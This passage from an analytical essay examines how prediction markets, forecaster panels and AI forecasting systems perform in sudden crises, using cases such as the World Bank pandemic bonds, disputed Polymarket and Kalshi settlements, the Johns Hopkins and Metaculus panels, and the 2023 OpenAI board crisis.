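| 0 | 0 | 47% |
| 25% | 5% | 60% |
| 40% | 5% | 76% |
| 5% | 25% | 31% |

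For unlikely events, mistaken Yes settlements matter most. With *a* and *c* again at 0.25 and 0.05, an event with a 1% chance has a fair price of 0.057, nearly all of which comes from the chance of a mistaken Yes. If the event's probability rises fivefold, to 5%, the price rises by only about half, to 0.085.

Once everyone knows the event happened, *p* is 1 and the price is 1 − *a*. A contract may therefore stay at 0.75 after a disaster even when nobody doubts that the disaster happened.

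### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The pandemic bonds that investors held when COVID-19 began show this last case on a large scale. The World Bank sold them in July 2017, after the Ebola crisis of 2014 had shown how slowly emergency money reached poor countries. Investors earned high interest, and they would lose some or all of their money to the affected countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus:

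| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Time | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Cases | A running total of at least 250 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in developing countries |
| Spread | More than one country with at least 20 deaths |
| Confirmation | More than 20% of cases confirmed |
| Growth | Exponential growth of cases in developing countries |

For the bonds' purposes, the outbreak began on December 31, 2019, so the 12 weeks ended on March 24. AIR Worldwide, the firm that calculated whether an outbreak met the conditions, then needed two weeks of WHO case counts and three days to report on them. The earliest it could rule was therefore April 9, according to Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting*. By then, the hundredth day of the outbreak, about 100,000 people had died worldwide. AIR found that cases in the eligible countries were not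 growing fast enough to meet the conditions, and its finding was binding.

The answer changed after one more week of data, and by April 17 AIR had reported that the outbreak met every condition. Ten days later the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. All of the money had reached them by September 30, nine months after the outbreak began.

Nobody doubted in March that there was a pandemic, so the bonds' prices reflected only how AIR was likely to apply the conditions. Gulf Times reported that a handful of specialized dealers were quoting the riskier bonds at a few cents on the dollar that month. Those dealers were right that investors would lose the money. But shortly before April 9, the bondholders were divided, even though they had the same contract and could see the same public case counts. One asset manager's calculations pointed to a loss, while another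 thought cases were growing too slowly to meet the conditions.

In *The future of pandemic financing*, Conor Meenan, a risk finance specialist at the Centre for Disaster Protection, offers a partial defense. Meenan points out that the payout exceeded all the public money invested in the facility. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums. Meenan also suggests that the reason for the wait was that early case counts fluctuate, and 12 weeks of them give a steadier picture.

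The profit is weak evidence that the insurance was a good purchase. The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* compares it to winning a lottery, which doesn't make the ticket a good bet. If a payout of that size had been the only one possible, it would have needed a 55% chance of happening within the three years for donors to break even on average. The delay also reduced what the money could do. The center cites WHO estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that.

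The bonds had already failed to pay for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, because fewer than 20 people were known to have died in any neighboring country. Whether such conditions are met depends on poor countries' ability to find and report cases. When the COVID-19 conditions were met, the world's poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the global total. But those cases came from 59 countries, so Meenan thinks a different measure would have shown a severe crisis much earlier. He adds that the bonds might not have paid at all if new cases had followed a slightly different path.

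Haiti's earthquake insurance worked much faster in 2010. Its payout depended mainly on the earthquake's magnitude, so the insurer could announce within hours that it would pay. Magnitude is an imperfect measure of harm, but instruments record it immediately and it doesn't depend on hospital counts.

### When a source changes what it measures

A question that names an official source can still become ambiguous if the source changes its methods. In February 2020, Good Judgment Open was running a question about the WHO's case count on March 20. That month, the WHO began to report "clinically diagnosed" patients, whom doctors had identified without a laboratory test, alongside confirmed cases. On February 17, after forecasters had been answering for 20 days, the site added a note that it would count both groups for as long as the WHO reported them.

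That decision was sensible and probably made no difference to this question, because the total was rising quickly when it passed 200,000. If the threshold had been close to the February count, the decision could have determined the answer. Forecasters would then have lost some points, but on an exchange the same note would have moved money from one group of traders to another.

Exchanges can deal with some of this in advance. Kalshi's *ENTITYOUTCOME*, its standard terms for sports contracts, ranks the acceptable sources, from the competition's organizers down to news agencies and broadcasters, and excludes any revision made after the contract expires. That works well for a final score. In an emergency, the first count is usually the least reliable, so a rule against revisions would make settlement faster but less accurate.

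Exchanges sometimes change the rules of existing contracts. During the U.S. government shutdown of October 2025, Kalshi used its emergency powers to amend the rules of contracts it had already certified to its regulator, citing the shutdown's expected effect on trading.

### How Polymarket and Kalshi decide

On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. According to Polymarket's documentation, others then have two hours to challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody challenges it, the contract settles and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A challenge leads to a second proposal, and if that is also challenged, the question goes to the holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token issued by a separate project of the same name. They debate the evidence in online chat channels for 24 to 48 hours, then have about 48 hours to vote.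 A disputed contract takes four to six days to settle, which is longer than many of the crises in question.

The token holders can choose Yes, No, an even split or "too early", according to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens committed to it, and losing voters forfeit some of their tokens to the winners. This rewards voting with the majority, so it encourages honest voting only if voters expect most others to be honest. Someone who thinks the right answer is No but expects most votes to go to Yes makes more money by voting Yes.

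The small bond also leaves obscure contracts vulnerable to false proposals. A trader with 10,000 losing shares would gain $10,000 if a false proposal went unchallenged and lose $750 if someone challenged it. The attempt is profitable on average if it has more than a 7% chance of going unchallenged for two hours. Traders on the other side of a busy market are watching, but a contract with few traders might have nobody awake to object.

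Many voters also place bets themselves. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarized by The Defiant (2026), linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had bet on the contract. The ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

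Disputes are rare but becoming more common. Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputed markets in roughly the first five months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. That is a tiny share of the markets it lists, but many of the listed markets are on sports scores and cryptocurrency prices, which leave little to argue about.

Kalshi decides outcomes itself. According to NexusFi, Kalshi's staff check the outcome against the source named in the contract after trading closes, and traders can contest the result before payout. Hard cases can go to an Outcome Review Committee drawn from the company's board. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* notes that traders have no independent body to appeal to, and that Kalshi can settle a contract at its last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to resolve.

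The CFTC, which regulates Kalshi, can still intervene. In July 2026 Kalshi adopted an emergency rule that would have forcibly closed certain existing trades. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and directed Kalshi to honor open trades involving Michigan residents.

### One raid, two answers

Polymarket's contract on a U.S. invasion of Venezuela required "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela." After U.S. forces captured Maduro and flew him out, President Trump said the United States would "run" the country.

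Brow's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as 'No'* reports that Polymarket added a note to the contract saying Trump's remark did not by itself make a "snatch-and-extract mission" an invasion. Traders had put about $6.24 million into the version with a January 31 deadline. Some accused the company of changing the meaning of the bet afterward, according to Quartz.

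The ruling was defensible, since the soldiers left without holding any territory. The word "intended" was a problem because traders had to predict both what the troops would do and how Polymarket would judge the government's purpose. A president's offhand remark could count as evidence of that purpose.

Fortune (2026) reported that a second contract, on whether Maduro would be out of power by January 31, resolved Yes because of the same raid. Someone who knew the whole plan in December should have bought that contract and sold the invasion contract. An official who watched only the invasion contract could have seen its price fall because traders correctly foresaw the raid.

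### One death, four exchanges

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the strikes of February 28, 2026. Several exchanges had contracts on whether he would leave office and settled them differently.

| Exchange | Question | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Out as supreme leader? | Last price before the first strike |
| Polymarket | Out by February 28? | Yes, after a dispute |
| Gemini | Still in office through March 31? | No |
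| PredictIt | Out of office by May 1? | Yes |

U.S. law allows the derivatives regulator to prohibit contracts involving war or assassination, and Kalshi says that regulated exchanges may not offer contracts that settle directly on a death. Its rules therefore provided that if Khamenei left office solely because he died, the contract would settle at the last price before his death. But the contract's title referred only to whether he would be out. Next Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* reports that as unconfirmed reports of his death circulated, Kalshi kept the contract on its front page through the day and clarified the rules twice before halting trading in the afternoon.

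People traded about $20 million of the contract that day. Many expected to receive a dollar a share, but the last price before the first strike, at 1:14 Eastern time, was two cents. Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that Kalshi later refunded fees and said it had covered everyone's losses, although some traders disputed this.

The clause also made the price useless as a warning of an assassination. Let *o* be the chance that Khamenei leaves office alive before the deadline and *d* the chance that he dies first. A buyer who pays *P* receives a dollar with probability *o* and gets roughly *P* back with probability *d*. The fair price therefore satisfies *P* = *o* + *dP*, which gives

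*P* = *o* / (1 − *d*)

If *o* is 2%, raising the chance of Khamenei's death from 10% to 50% moves the price only from 0.022 to 0.04. Traders on Kalshi could therefore have been certain that an attack was coming and still paid about two cents, the price Next Event Horizon cites as a sign that prediction markets did not foresee his fall. Polymarket's price of 0.01 on Friday night is better evidence, because death counted as leaving office there.

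Polymarket's deadline fell on the day of the strike, and its rules relied on "a consensus of credible reporting", so traders argued over whether the reports published by midnight amounted to a consensus. Gemini and PredictIt avoided that argument largely because their deadlines were weeks away, which left time for the facts to become clear.

In March Kalshi added the death clause to its general rulebook. It can now halt trading whenever it reasonably believes that the subject of a contract has died, that death is imminent, or that events leading to it may be under way. In such an emergency, trading could stop within minutes of the first report, leaving people without a current price to use.

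### A "permanent" peace

In June 2026 Polymarket traders had to decide whether an agreement between the United States and Iran was a "permanent peace deal". The rules reproduced in Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?* (2026) required an agreement stating explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, and they excluded temporary agreements. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that people had traded $345 million across the contract's different deadlines by June 15.

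Around June 14, the contract for a deal by June 15 implied a 16% chance, according to Struct. Trump then announced that the deal was complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed that the two countries had finalized a memorandum. The memorandum declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations", but it also committed both sides to reach a final agreement within 60 days. Trump did not sign it in public until June 17, two days after the deadline.

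Voters settled the contract as Yes. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* reports that seven token holders had 50.3% of the votes and all chose Yes, according to a count by Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300 on the contract. Ynetnews concludes that seven people effectively decided the matter. But while voting was still under way, more than 99% of the votes were for Yes, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). If that share held, about 98% of the remaining votes also went to Yes, so the seven did not overrule the other voters.

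Near-unanimity is still weak evidence that the ruling was right, because the system rewards people for joining the majority. The Yes side had a reasonable case on the word "permanent", since the memorandum used it. Its case on the date was weaker. Aganihu says that before the deadline Iran withdrew its statement and said the deal was not yet signed.

By June 17 the price was about a dollar. That day Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the agreement, "we'll go back to shooting at them". The price reflected traders' confidence about how the vote would end, so a reader who took it for the probability of lasting peace would have been misled.

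### A sale nobody had announced

Another June dispute arose from the delay between an event and its disclosure. Polymarket had asked whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. The company disclosed a sale in a regulatory filing after that date, and traders who had bet on Yes argued that the sale itself came before the deadline. UMA voters chose No with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

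A contract that pays only on what was public by the deadline can settle promptly, but it lets a company influence the outcome by choosing when to publish. If the contract covers events by Friday and the company doesn't expect to disclose them until Monday, a low price on Thursday may mean only that traders expect a late announcement. A contract that also counts events disclosed after the deadline avoids this problem, but it ties up traders' money for longer.

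### Pressure on a reporter

On March 10, 2026, during the war with Iran, a missile exploded in a forested area outside the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that it had hit open ground and hurt nobody. Traders had put more than $14 million into a Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The contract did not count intercepted missiles, even if they landed and caused damage, so the outcome depended on whether this missile had been intercepted.

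People who had bet on No began to ask Fabian to change the report. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how the requests escalated. Someone circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree to a correction. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him. One man then sent threats that mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings, and said that Fabian was about to cost the bettors $900,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that The Washington Post reviewed one of the messages.

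Fabian did not change the report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

Requiring several news outlets to agree might not have protected Fabian. An Indian news site had already quoted his account, so if he had changed his article, other outlets could have repeated the change and appeared to confirm it independently. The bettors also had some reason to think pressure might work, because few people could check whether a warhead or falling debris had landed. Fabian relied on the Israeli military and on footage of the explosion, which looked too large for a fragment. If he had been less sure, or had wanted the money, he might have changed the article, and traders elsewhere would have had little chance of finding out.

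### Wording that held up

The clearest questions concerned something that many people could observe independently, such as whether a leader still held office, and counted every way the outcome could happen. PredictIt's contract covered resignation, removal and any other way of vacating the office, so nobody needed to classify the strike that killed Khamenei. Kalshi's contract was about the same fact but had an exception that was not in its title.

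Questions that required judging whether a word applied did worse. "Invasion" and "permanent" both led to disputes, and so did "suit", in a 2025 Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear one before July. Several news organizations called his outfit of June 25 a suit, but the contract was heading for No, according to *'This Isn't Decentralized,' Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy's Suit Controversy Unfolds*. The dispute arose even though the contract drew $237 million in trading and there were abundant photographs of the outfit.

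These cases became news because they went wrong, so they can't show how often each kind of wording fails. Comparing different contracts on the same event is still informative, as with Maduro's capture and Khamenei's death. In both, the questions about who held office settled more easily than those that depended on a motive, a cause of death or a same-day consensus.

Numerical criteria remove most arguments about meaning, but they can introduce other problems, such as delay. The pandemic bonds had exact thresholds and a binding calculation, and they still paid too late to help contain the outbreak. An earthquake's magnitude works better because it is measured immediately, without depending on the victims' ability to report.

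A question can also become so precise that its answer no longer matters. After the argument over the Iran agreement, Polymarket listed a contract on whether the two countries would physically sign it by June 30. Electronic signatures did not count, and the rules covered the case where each side signed its own translated copy. That contract would be much easier to settle than one on permanent peace, but no one could learn from its price whether the fighting was over.

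## Forecaster panels and AI forecasters

A standing panel is a group of forecasters that an organization recruits before it needs them. The organization combines their probabilities into one forecast, as Metaculus does. Panelists have little or nothing to gain or lose from any one answer, so nobody would have threatened Emanuel Fabian over a panel's question. AI systems can now do the forecasters' job.

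### How a panel combines its forecasts

Suppose an official asks a panel of five forecasters whether a troubled bank will fail by Friday. The organizer gives more weight to members with good track records and recently updated forecasts.

| Forecaster | Probability | Last update | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | yesterday | 1 |
| B | 10% | yesterday | 1 |
| C | 10% | this morning | 1 |
| D | 20% | this morning | 2 |
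| E | 60% | ten minutes ago | 5 |

The median is 10%, the simple average is 21% and the weighted average is 36.5%. The median would be the same if E had answered 99%, which protects the panel from one careless or dishonest member. But in a sudden crisis, E may be the only one who has seen the news. The weighted average reflects E's warning, but it relies heavily on E and would be 13% without E's answer.

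Many panels then push the combined forecast away from 50%, a step called extremizing, because each member has only part of the evidence. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two forecasters have each seen a different clue that raises it to 70%. Someone with both clues would put the chance at 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is only 70%.

For rare events, this correction can move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose the bank starts with a 1% chance of failing, and two forecasters have each seen an independent clue that raises it to 10%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 11, so both together raise the chance to about 55%. The correction would instead push the 10% average further from 50%, lowering the forecast. But if both forecasters had read the same article, 10% would be right. An organizer can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the clues were independent,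 so an emergency panel should also ask its members for their reasons.

### What a panel avoids and what it loses

A forecaster panel does not depend on buy and sell orders, which can disappear in a crisis, and its members cannot make a fortune by causing the disaster they are forecasting. Officials can also consult a panel privately, which avoids the risk of a public price starting a run.

But a panel offers insiders at most a better score for revealing what they know, while a soldier who knows about a raid can profit from it anonymously on an exchange. Panelists also have less reason than traders to update quickly. Metaculus, for example, has averaged scores over the whole time a question is open. If a question is open for three weeks and a forecaster sleeps for eight hours after major news, the outdated forecast stands for less than 2% of that time.

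### The Johns Hopkins disease panel

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University ran a disease-forecasting panel from January 2019 to March 2020, so it was already running when COVID-19 appeared. In total, 562 volunteers made 10,750 forecasts on 61 questions about 19 diseases. Just over half of the volunteers were public-health professionals. The panel also included 132 skilled forecasters from Hypermind, which supplied the platform, and only five of them worked in public health.

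The researchers gave more weight to people who updated often and had been accurate before. They kept only the most recent 30% of forecasts on each question, averaged them and extremized the result. The table compares this method with simpler ones on 54 of the questions. It uses the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on all possible answers and runs from 0 to 2. A 50% forecast on a yes/no question therefore scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

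| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average individual | 0.466 |
| Equal probability on every answer | 0.465 |
| Simple average of everyone | 0.331 |
| Simple average of the most recent 30% | 0.276 |
| Full method | 0.245 |

The average panel member did no better than chance, but no individual beat the full method of combining their forecasts. Nearly two thirds of the method's advantage over a simple average came from keeping only recent forecasts. People who update often may also be better forecasters, which could explain some of that gain, but the result suggests that old forecasts make a panel meaningfully less accurate.

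The panel was still slow for a sudden crisis. The correct answer typically took a lasting lead in the panel's forecasts 42% of the way through a question's life, or about day 13 of a month-long question. The researchers also added only about one question a week, usually on a Monday.

The researchers also found that forecasters seemed to do better where official case counts were frequent and reliable, so the panel was probably weakest in the outbreaks where officials most needed help. They acknowledged that the ranges on some questions were too low, a fault that also weakened other forecasts of early COVID-19. Two of the researchers were partners in Hypermind, which gave them a commercial interest in a good result.

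### Omicron: new questions every three weeks

Metaculus and the Virginia Department of Health tried to keep up with the COVID-19 pandemic by replacing their forecasting questions as it developed. Between November 2021 and March 2022, 129 people made 8,355 predictions on 60 questions about cases, hospital patients and vaccinations. The questions came in six three-week rounds, and the organizers could change the topics and ranges between rounds.

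The panel still underestimated the Omicron surge. In the round that began on December 3, forecasts of cases four and eight weeks ahead rose quickly, but they tended to match the latest count instead of projecting its growth. The top of the allowed range also limited some forecasts. In the next round, actual cases passed the top of the range, while the combined forecast stayed below it until the final few days. After the wave peaked, forecasts were mostly too high. Overall, the panel was about as accurate as a combination of national computer models, which also underestimated the surge.

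Prediction markets offered little competition. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets averaged only $8,000 in trading, according to Asterisk. One contract, on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December 2021, stood at 3% a week before Omicron hit but resolved Yes.

The panel was more useful for working out what was already happening. On December 20, the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Omicron had caused 73% of the previous week's cases, with an interval from 34% to 95%. Metaculus forecasters quickly objected that the variant could not have spread that far at its estimated growth rate, and the agency later revised the figure to 22.5%. The panel also reacted quickly to new research. After two studies on December 22 found that Omicron was less likely than the earlier Delta variant to put people in the hospital, the panel's probability that Omicron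 was less deadly rose from 67% on December 21 to 80% on December 23.

Because Metaculus had no large bets at stake, it could experiment with looser rules for settling questions. It allowed a question about Omicron's growth advantage to be settled using preliminary papers from authors with a reliable reputation, a rule that would invite disputes on an exchange. The forecast was a 30% advantage, and the answer was 37%.

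To encourage independent thinking, Metaculus also hid the combined forecast from participants for the first three sevenths of each question's life, or nine days out of 21. That delay would be a problem in an emergency. An emergency panel could still encourage independent thinking by showing the early forecast only to officials.

### Good Judgment grades itself

Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) reviews its professional superforecasters' record on nine questions about the return to normal life, such as when Disney World would reopen. It rates eight of the nine as accurate, meaning a Brier score below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question, a forecaster who gave the right answer a 69% chance throughout would meet that standard.

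Some of these forecasts were impressive. In late April 2020 the panel already favored June or July for the return of professional baseball or football, and baseball returned on July 23. The panel scored 0.007 on the question, even though sportswriters still doubted in June that there would be a baseball season.

However, the company chose the nine questions from more than 40 on COVID-19, set the grading thresholds and sells the forecasts it was grading. It compared the panel with press statements, not with other people who answered the same questions. Its grades can also be generous. For the question on passenger traffic at Los Angeles airport, the panel gave the correct answer more than a 50% chance on only 48% of days, but its score of 0.151 still counts as accurate. The report also gives two scores for the Tokyo Olympics question, 0.086 and 0.109, which fall on opposite sides of its threshold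 for "highly accurate".

The panel's weakest forecast was about when German football fans could return to stadiums. In early July the panel began to favor the correct period, but it moved away from it in August after Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out an early return. Fans returned on September 19. The forecasters had reason to trust Merkel, but officials can be wrong about what their own country will do next.

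The nine questions stayed open for between 77 and 351 days, so they are weak evidence about forecasting over hours. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from July 2026, describes a faster case. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, futures traders swung toward expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecast, and they were right. In February 2020, the same reluctance to react had led them to forecast far too few COVID-19 cases. A panel that updates slowly will do well when an alarm is false and badly when it is real, so a few successes in either case can't show whether it updates at the right speed.

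### Teams that watch for emergencies

Officials can consult a panel only about dangers they already suspect. Sentinel, a nonprofit, looks for new ones. It uses language models to sort through millions of news items a week. Human forecasters then put probabilities on the most worrying developments, and the team publishes a weekly brief.

Sentinel's early plan also called for its forecasters to alert an emergency response team, and then the public, when they judged a risk high enough. They would keep forecasting while the team responded. The events to watch included cyberattacks and North Korean missile tests.

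The response side has been slower to build. In November 2025, Sur and Sempere (2025, *Sentinel*) were still raising money for a multichannel alert system and a head of emergency response, and had secured $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget. A weekly brief alone is too slow for a sudden crisis, because the next issue would come out an average of three and a half days after the event.

Any team of this kind would need years to build a meaningful record of hits and false alarms. Suppose it raises ten alerts a year and correctly gives each a 5% chance of a catastrophe. There is still a 36% chance that all 20 alerts in its first two years will be false alarms. It could be scored sooner on smaller events, such as whether an outbreak reaches a second country, but skill at predicting those might not carry over to catastrophes.

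### AI forecasters against the best humans

By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A typical system searches for news, breaks the question into parts, uses one or more language models to produce several forecasts, and combines those forecasts.

Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, with ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. To score a question, it divides the bots' probability for the true outcome by the Pros' probability, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. A score of −20 means the bots' probability for the true outcome was about 18% lower than the Pros'.

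| Tournament | Bot team's average score against Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

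ForecastBench, a separate benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives similar results. An earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

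Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench's human forecasts all date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment competes with AI forecasters for clients, but both weaknesses are real. The near-tie in Metaculus's comparison is stronger evidence, because its Pros answer new questions each season and, at least in the spring, could read one another's forecasts and comments.

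AI systems are also much faster and cheaper than human forecasters. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take a human forecaster a week. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but is also an experienced forecaster who argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best humans. In a 2025 survey of bot makers, the leading prizewinners spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, running a bot on one question every half hour for a day would cost about $67.

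### Borrowed prices and shared errors

Some AI forecasts rely heavily on market prices. ForecastBench lets forecasters see each market question's price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates how much that price improves scores on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

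These simple models could not search the news, so the price was their main source of current information. The more advanced systems can search, but most did not beat the market either. Dominus compared 527 entries with the newer price from the day the forecasts were due, and 442 were clearly worse. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to clearly beating that price.

An AI forecast that repeats a market price adds no independent information. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market's accuracy on U.S. interest-rate decisions, but the system's explanation of one forecast said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." In an emergency so new that no exchange has listed a contract, such a system would have no price to use. If a contract existed but someone had manipulated its price, the system might repeat the error.

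AI forecasters can also share errors because they share a base model, the underlying language model that their makers build on. After Metaculus's spring tournament, the ten highest-placed outside bot makers to answer a survey all reported using recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine used the same one, GPT-5.4. If the errors of *n* forecasts are equally large and have correlation ρ, their average is only as good as that of

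*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.6, ten bots are worth 1.6 independent forecasters, and 274 bots are worth 1.7. The true correlation may be lower, but adding bots has not helped in practice. In the summer tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the top ten, probably because weak bots dragged it down.

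If an AI emergency involved the base model that many of the best forecasting bots share, and its developer shut the model down, those bots could all stop working at once.

### Ordinary questions and breaking news

These benchmarks don't measure how well AI systems forecast in the first hours of a crisis. Typical Metaculus questions in the spring asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The bots had 90 minutes to answer each one, at any time of day or night, which shows they can work quickly. But it is easier to answer quickly when someone wrote the question in advance, about an event weeks away, than when the only reports available may be false. Alexander says researchers still need to learn how AI accuracy declines on less traditional questions.

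Testing AI systems on past crises is difficult because their training data or search results may reveal the outcome. A model trained on text from after March 2023 has been trained on reports that Silicon Valley Bank failed. An older model can still get the outcome from a search tool that returns a later article. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, calls reliably enforcing an information cutoff "a surprisingly challenging" problem. Leaks affected only 1.65% of the system's search results, but a single article that reveals the outcome is enough to make a question useless as a test.

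Some known weaknesses of AI forecasters would matter more in a crisis. De Neufville reports that they can't read some web pages that humans can, are sometimes overconfident, and sometimes miss connections. A company's live status page might be one such page. Their speed also helps only if their sources are sound. A bot that had read the false report of explosions at the White House in 2013 could have produced a confident forecast before anyone had time to check the report.

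## AI incidents so far: who knew first and what prices showed

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. About 700 employees threatened to leave, and by early Wednesday Altman had agreed to return. The crisis was over who ran the company, and no AI system had failed, so it can't show how quickly prices would reflect news of such a failure. It is still a useful case because it was sudden and people could bet on it while it lasted.

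### Five days at OpenAI

Four directors decided in private to dismiss Altman, and traders did not see it coming. Manifold had listed a market on his future at OpenAI in September, and Astral Codex Ten's *Multiple Alt-ernatives* notes that the price held steady until the day the board acted, then collapsed.

By Sunday Polymarket already had eight contracts on what would happen next, with more than $250,000 in them, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023). Traders could bet on whether Altman would return by the end of the year, announce a new company or face criminal charges, among other things. These questions were easier to write than the early COVID-19 ones because nobody had to guess the scale of an epidemic.

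The table combines CoinDesk's prices, including those in *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023), with Kalshi's own account, *But can they predict which board members will survive the coming purge?*. The weekend news comes from *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go* (Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy) and *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023).

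| Eastern time | News | Price of Altman's return |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | Altman discusses coming back | |
| Late Sunday | OpenAI names Emmett Shear interim chief executive | 0.10 on Polymarket |
| Monday, midday | | 0.18 on Polymarket |
| Late Monday | Bloomberg reports intensive negotiations | 0.55 on Polymarket, about 0.60 on Kalshi |
| Tuesday afternoon | | up to 0.88 on Kalshi |
| Last close before the announcement | | 0.76 on Kalshi |
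| Early Wednesday | OpenAI announces an agreement for Altman's return | |

Kalshi's price gave readers about a day's notice of the return, but someone who looked at Polymarket on Sunday night would have thought it very unlikely. In its promotional account, Kalshi calls the return a "foregone conclusion" for its traders, but a price of 0.76 implied almost a one-in-four chance that it would not happen.

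Traders were less sure about the timing. On Monday night, Polymarket's return contract stood at 0.55, while another contract implied a 68% chance that Shear would be chief executive at the end of the week. Because the two men could not both hold the job, these prices implied at least a 23% chance (0.55 + 0.68 − 1) that Shear would last the week and Altman would return later, and at most a 32% chance that Altman would return that week. OpenAI announced his return about a day later. The Shear contract drew only about $40,000, though, so its price is weak evidence of what traders thought.

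The agreement was also only "in principle", but the rules that Struct reproduces required Altman to resume the role by December 31. CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023) reported that the contract was still unsettled after Altman and OpenAI had both announced his return. The profits it lists for two traders imply that a Yes share was then worth about $0.98, so traders saw little risk that the deal or the settlement would fail. The largest remaining No position, which had lost about $10,000, belonged to an account named after Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI chief scientist who had reportedly helped remove Altman. Anyone can choose such a name, and a trader who copied the account hoping for inside knowledge would also have lost money.

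### Why did the board act?

An official watching that weekend would have wanted to know whether the board had acted because of a dangerous AI system. Manifold's users bet 1.7 million units of play money on a market about why the board dismissed Altman, but for some time its prices were almost impossible to interpret. Anyone could add an answer, and people added near-duplicates such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". The market's creator had also promised to count every true answer as true, which rewarded vague answers.

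A second market offered mutually exclusive answers, and its creator could apparently split the credit among them, such as 90% to a dispute over board seats and 10% to an AI breakthrough. Its traders concluded that Altman had tried to push out a director. They were also right to doubt a Reuters report that a breakthrough in a model called Q* had set off his firing.

Astral Codex Ten points out that a fixed list has its own weakness. If the true explanation emerges after the list is set, it falls under "Other", and readers can't learn from the price of "Other" what happened. The early Metaculus question on COVID-19 had the same flaw, with most of its probability in an open-ended top category.

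### DeepSeek's week

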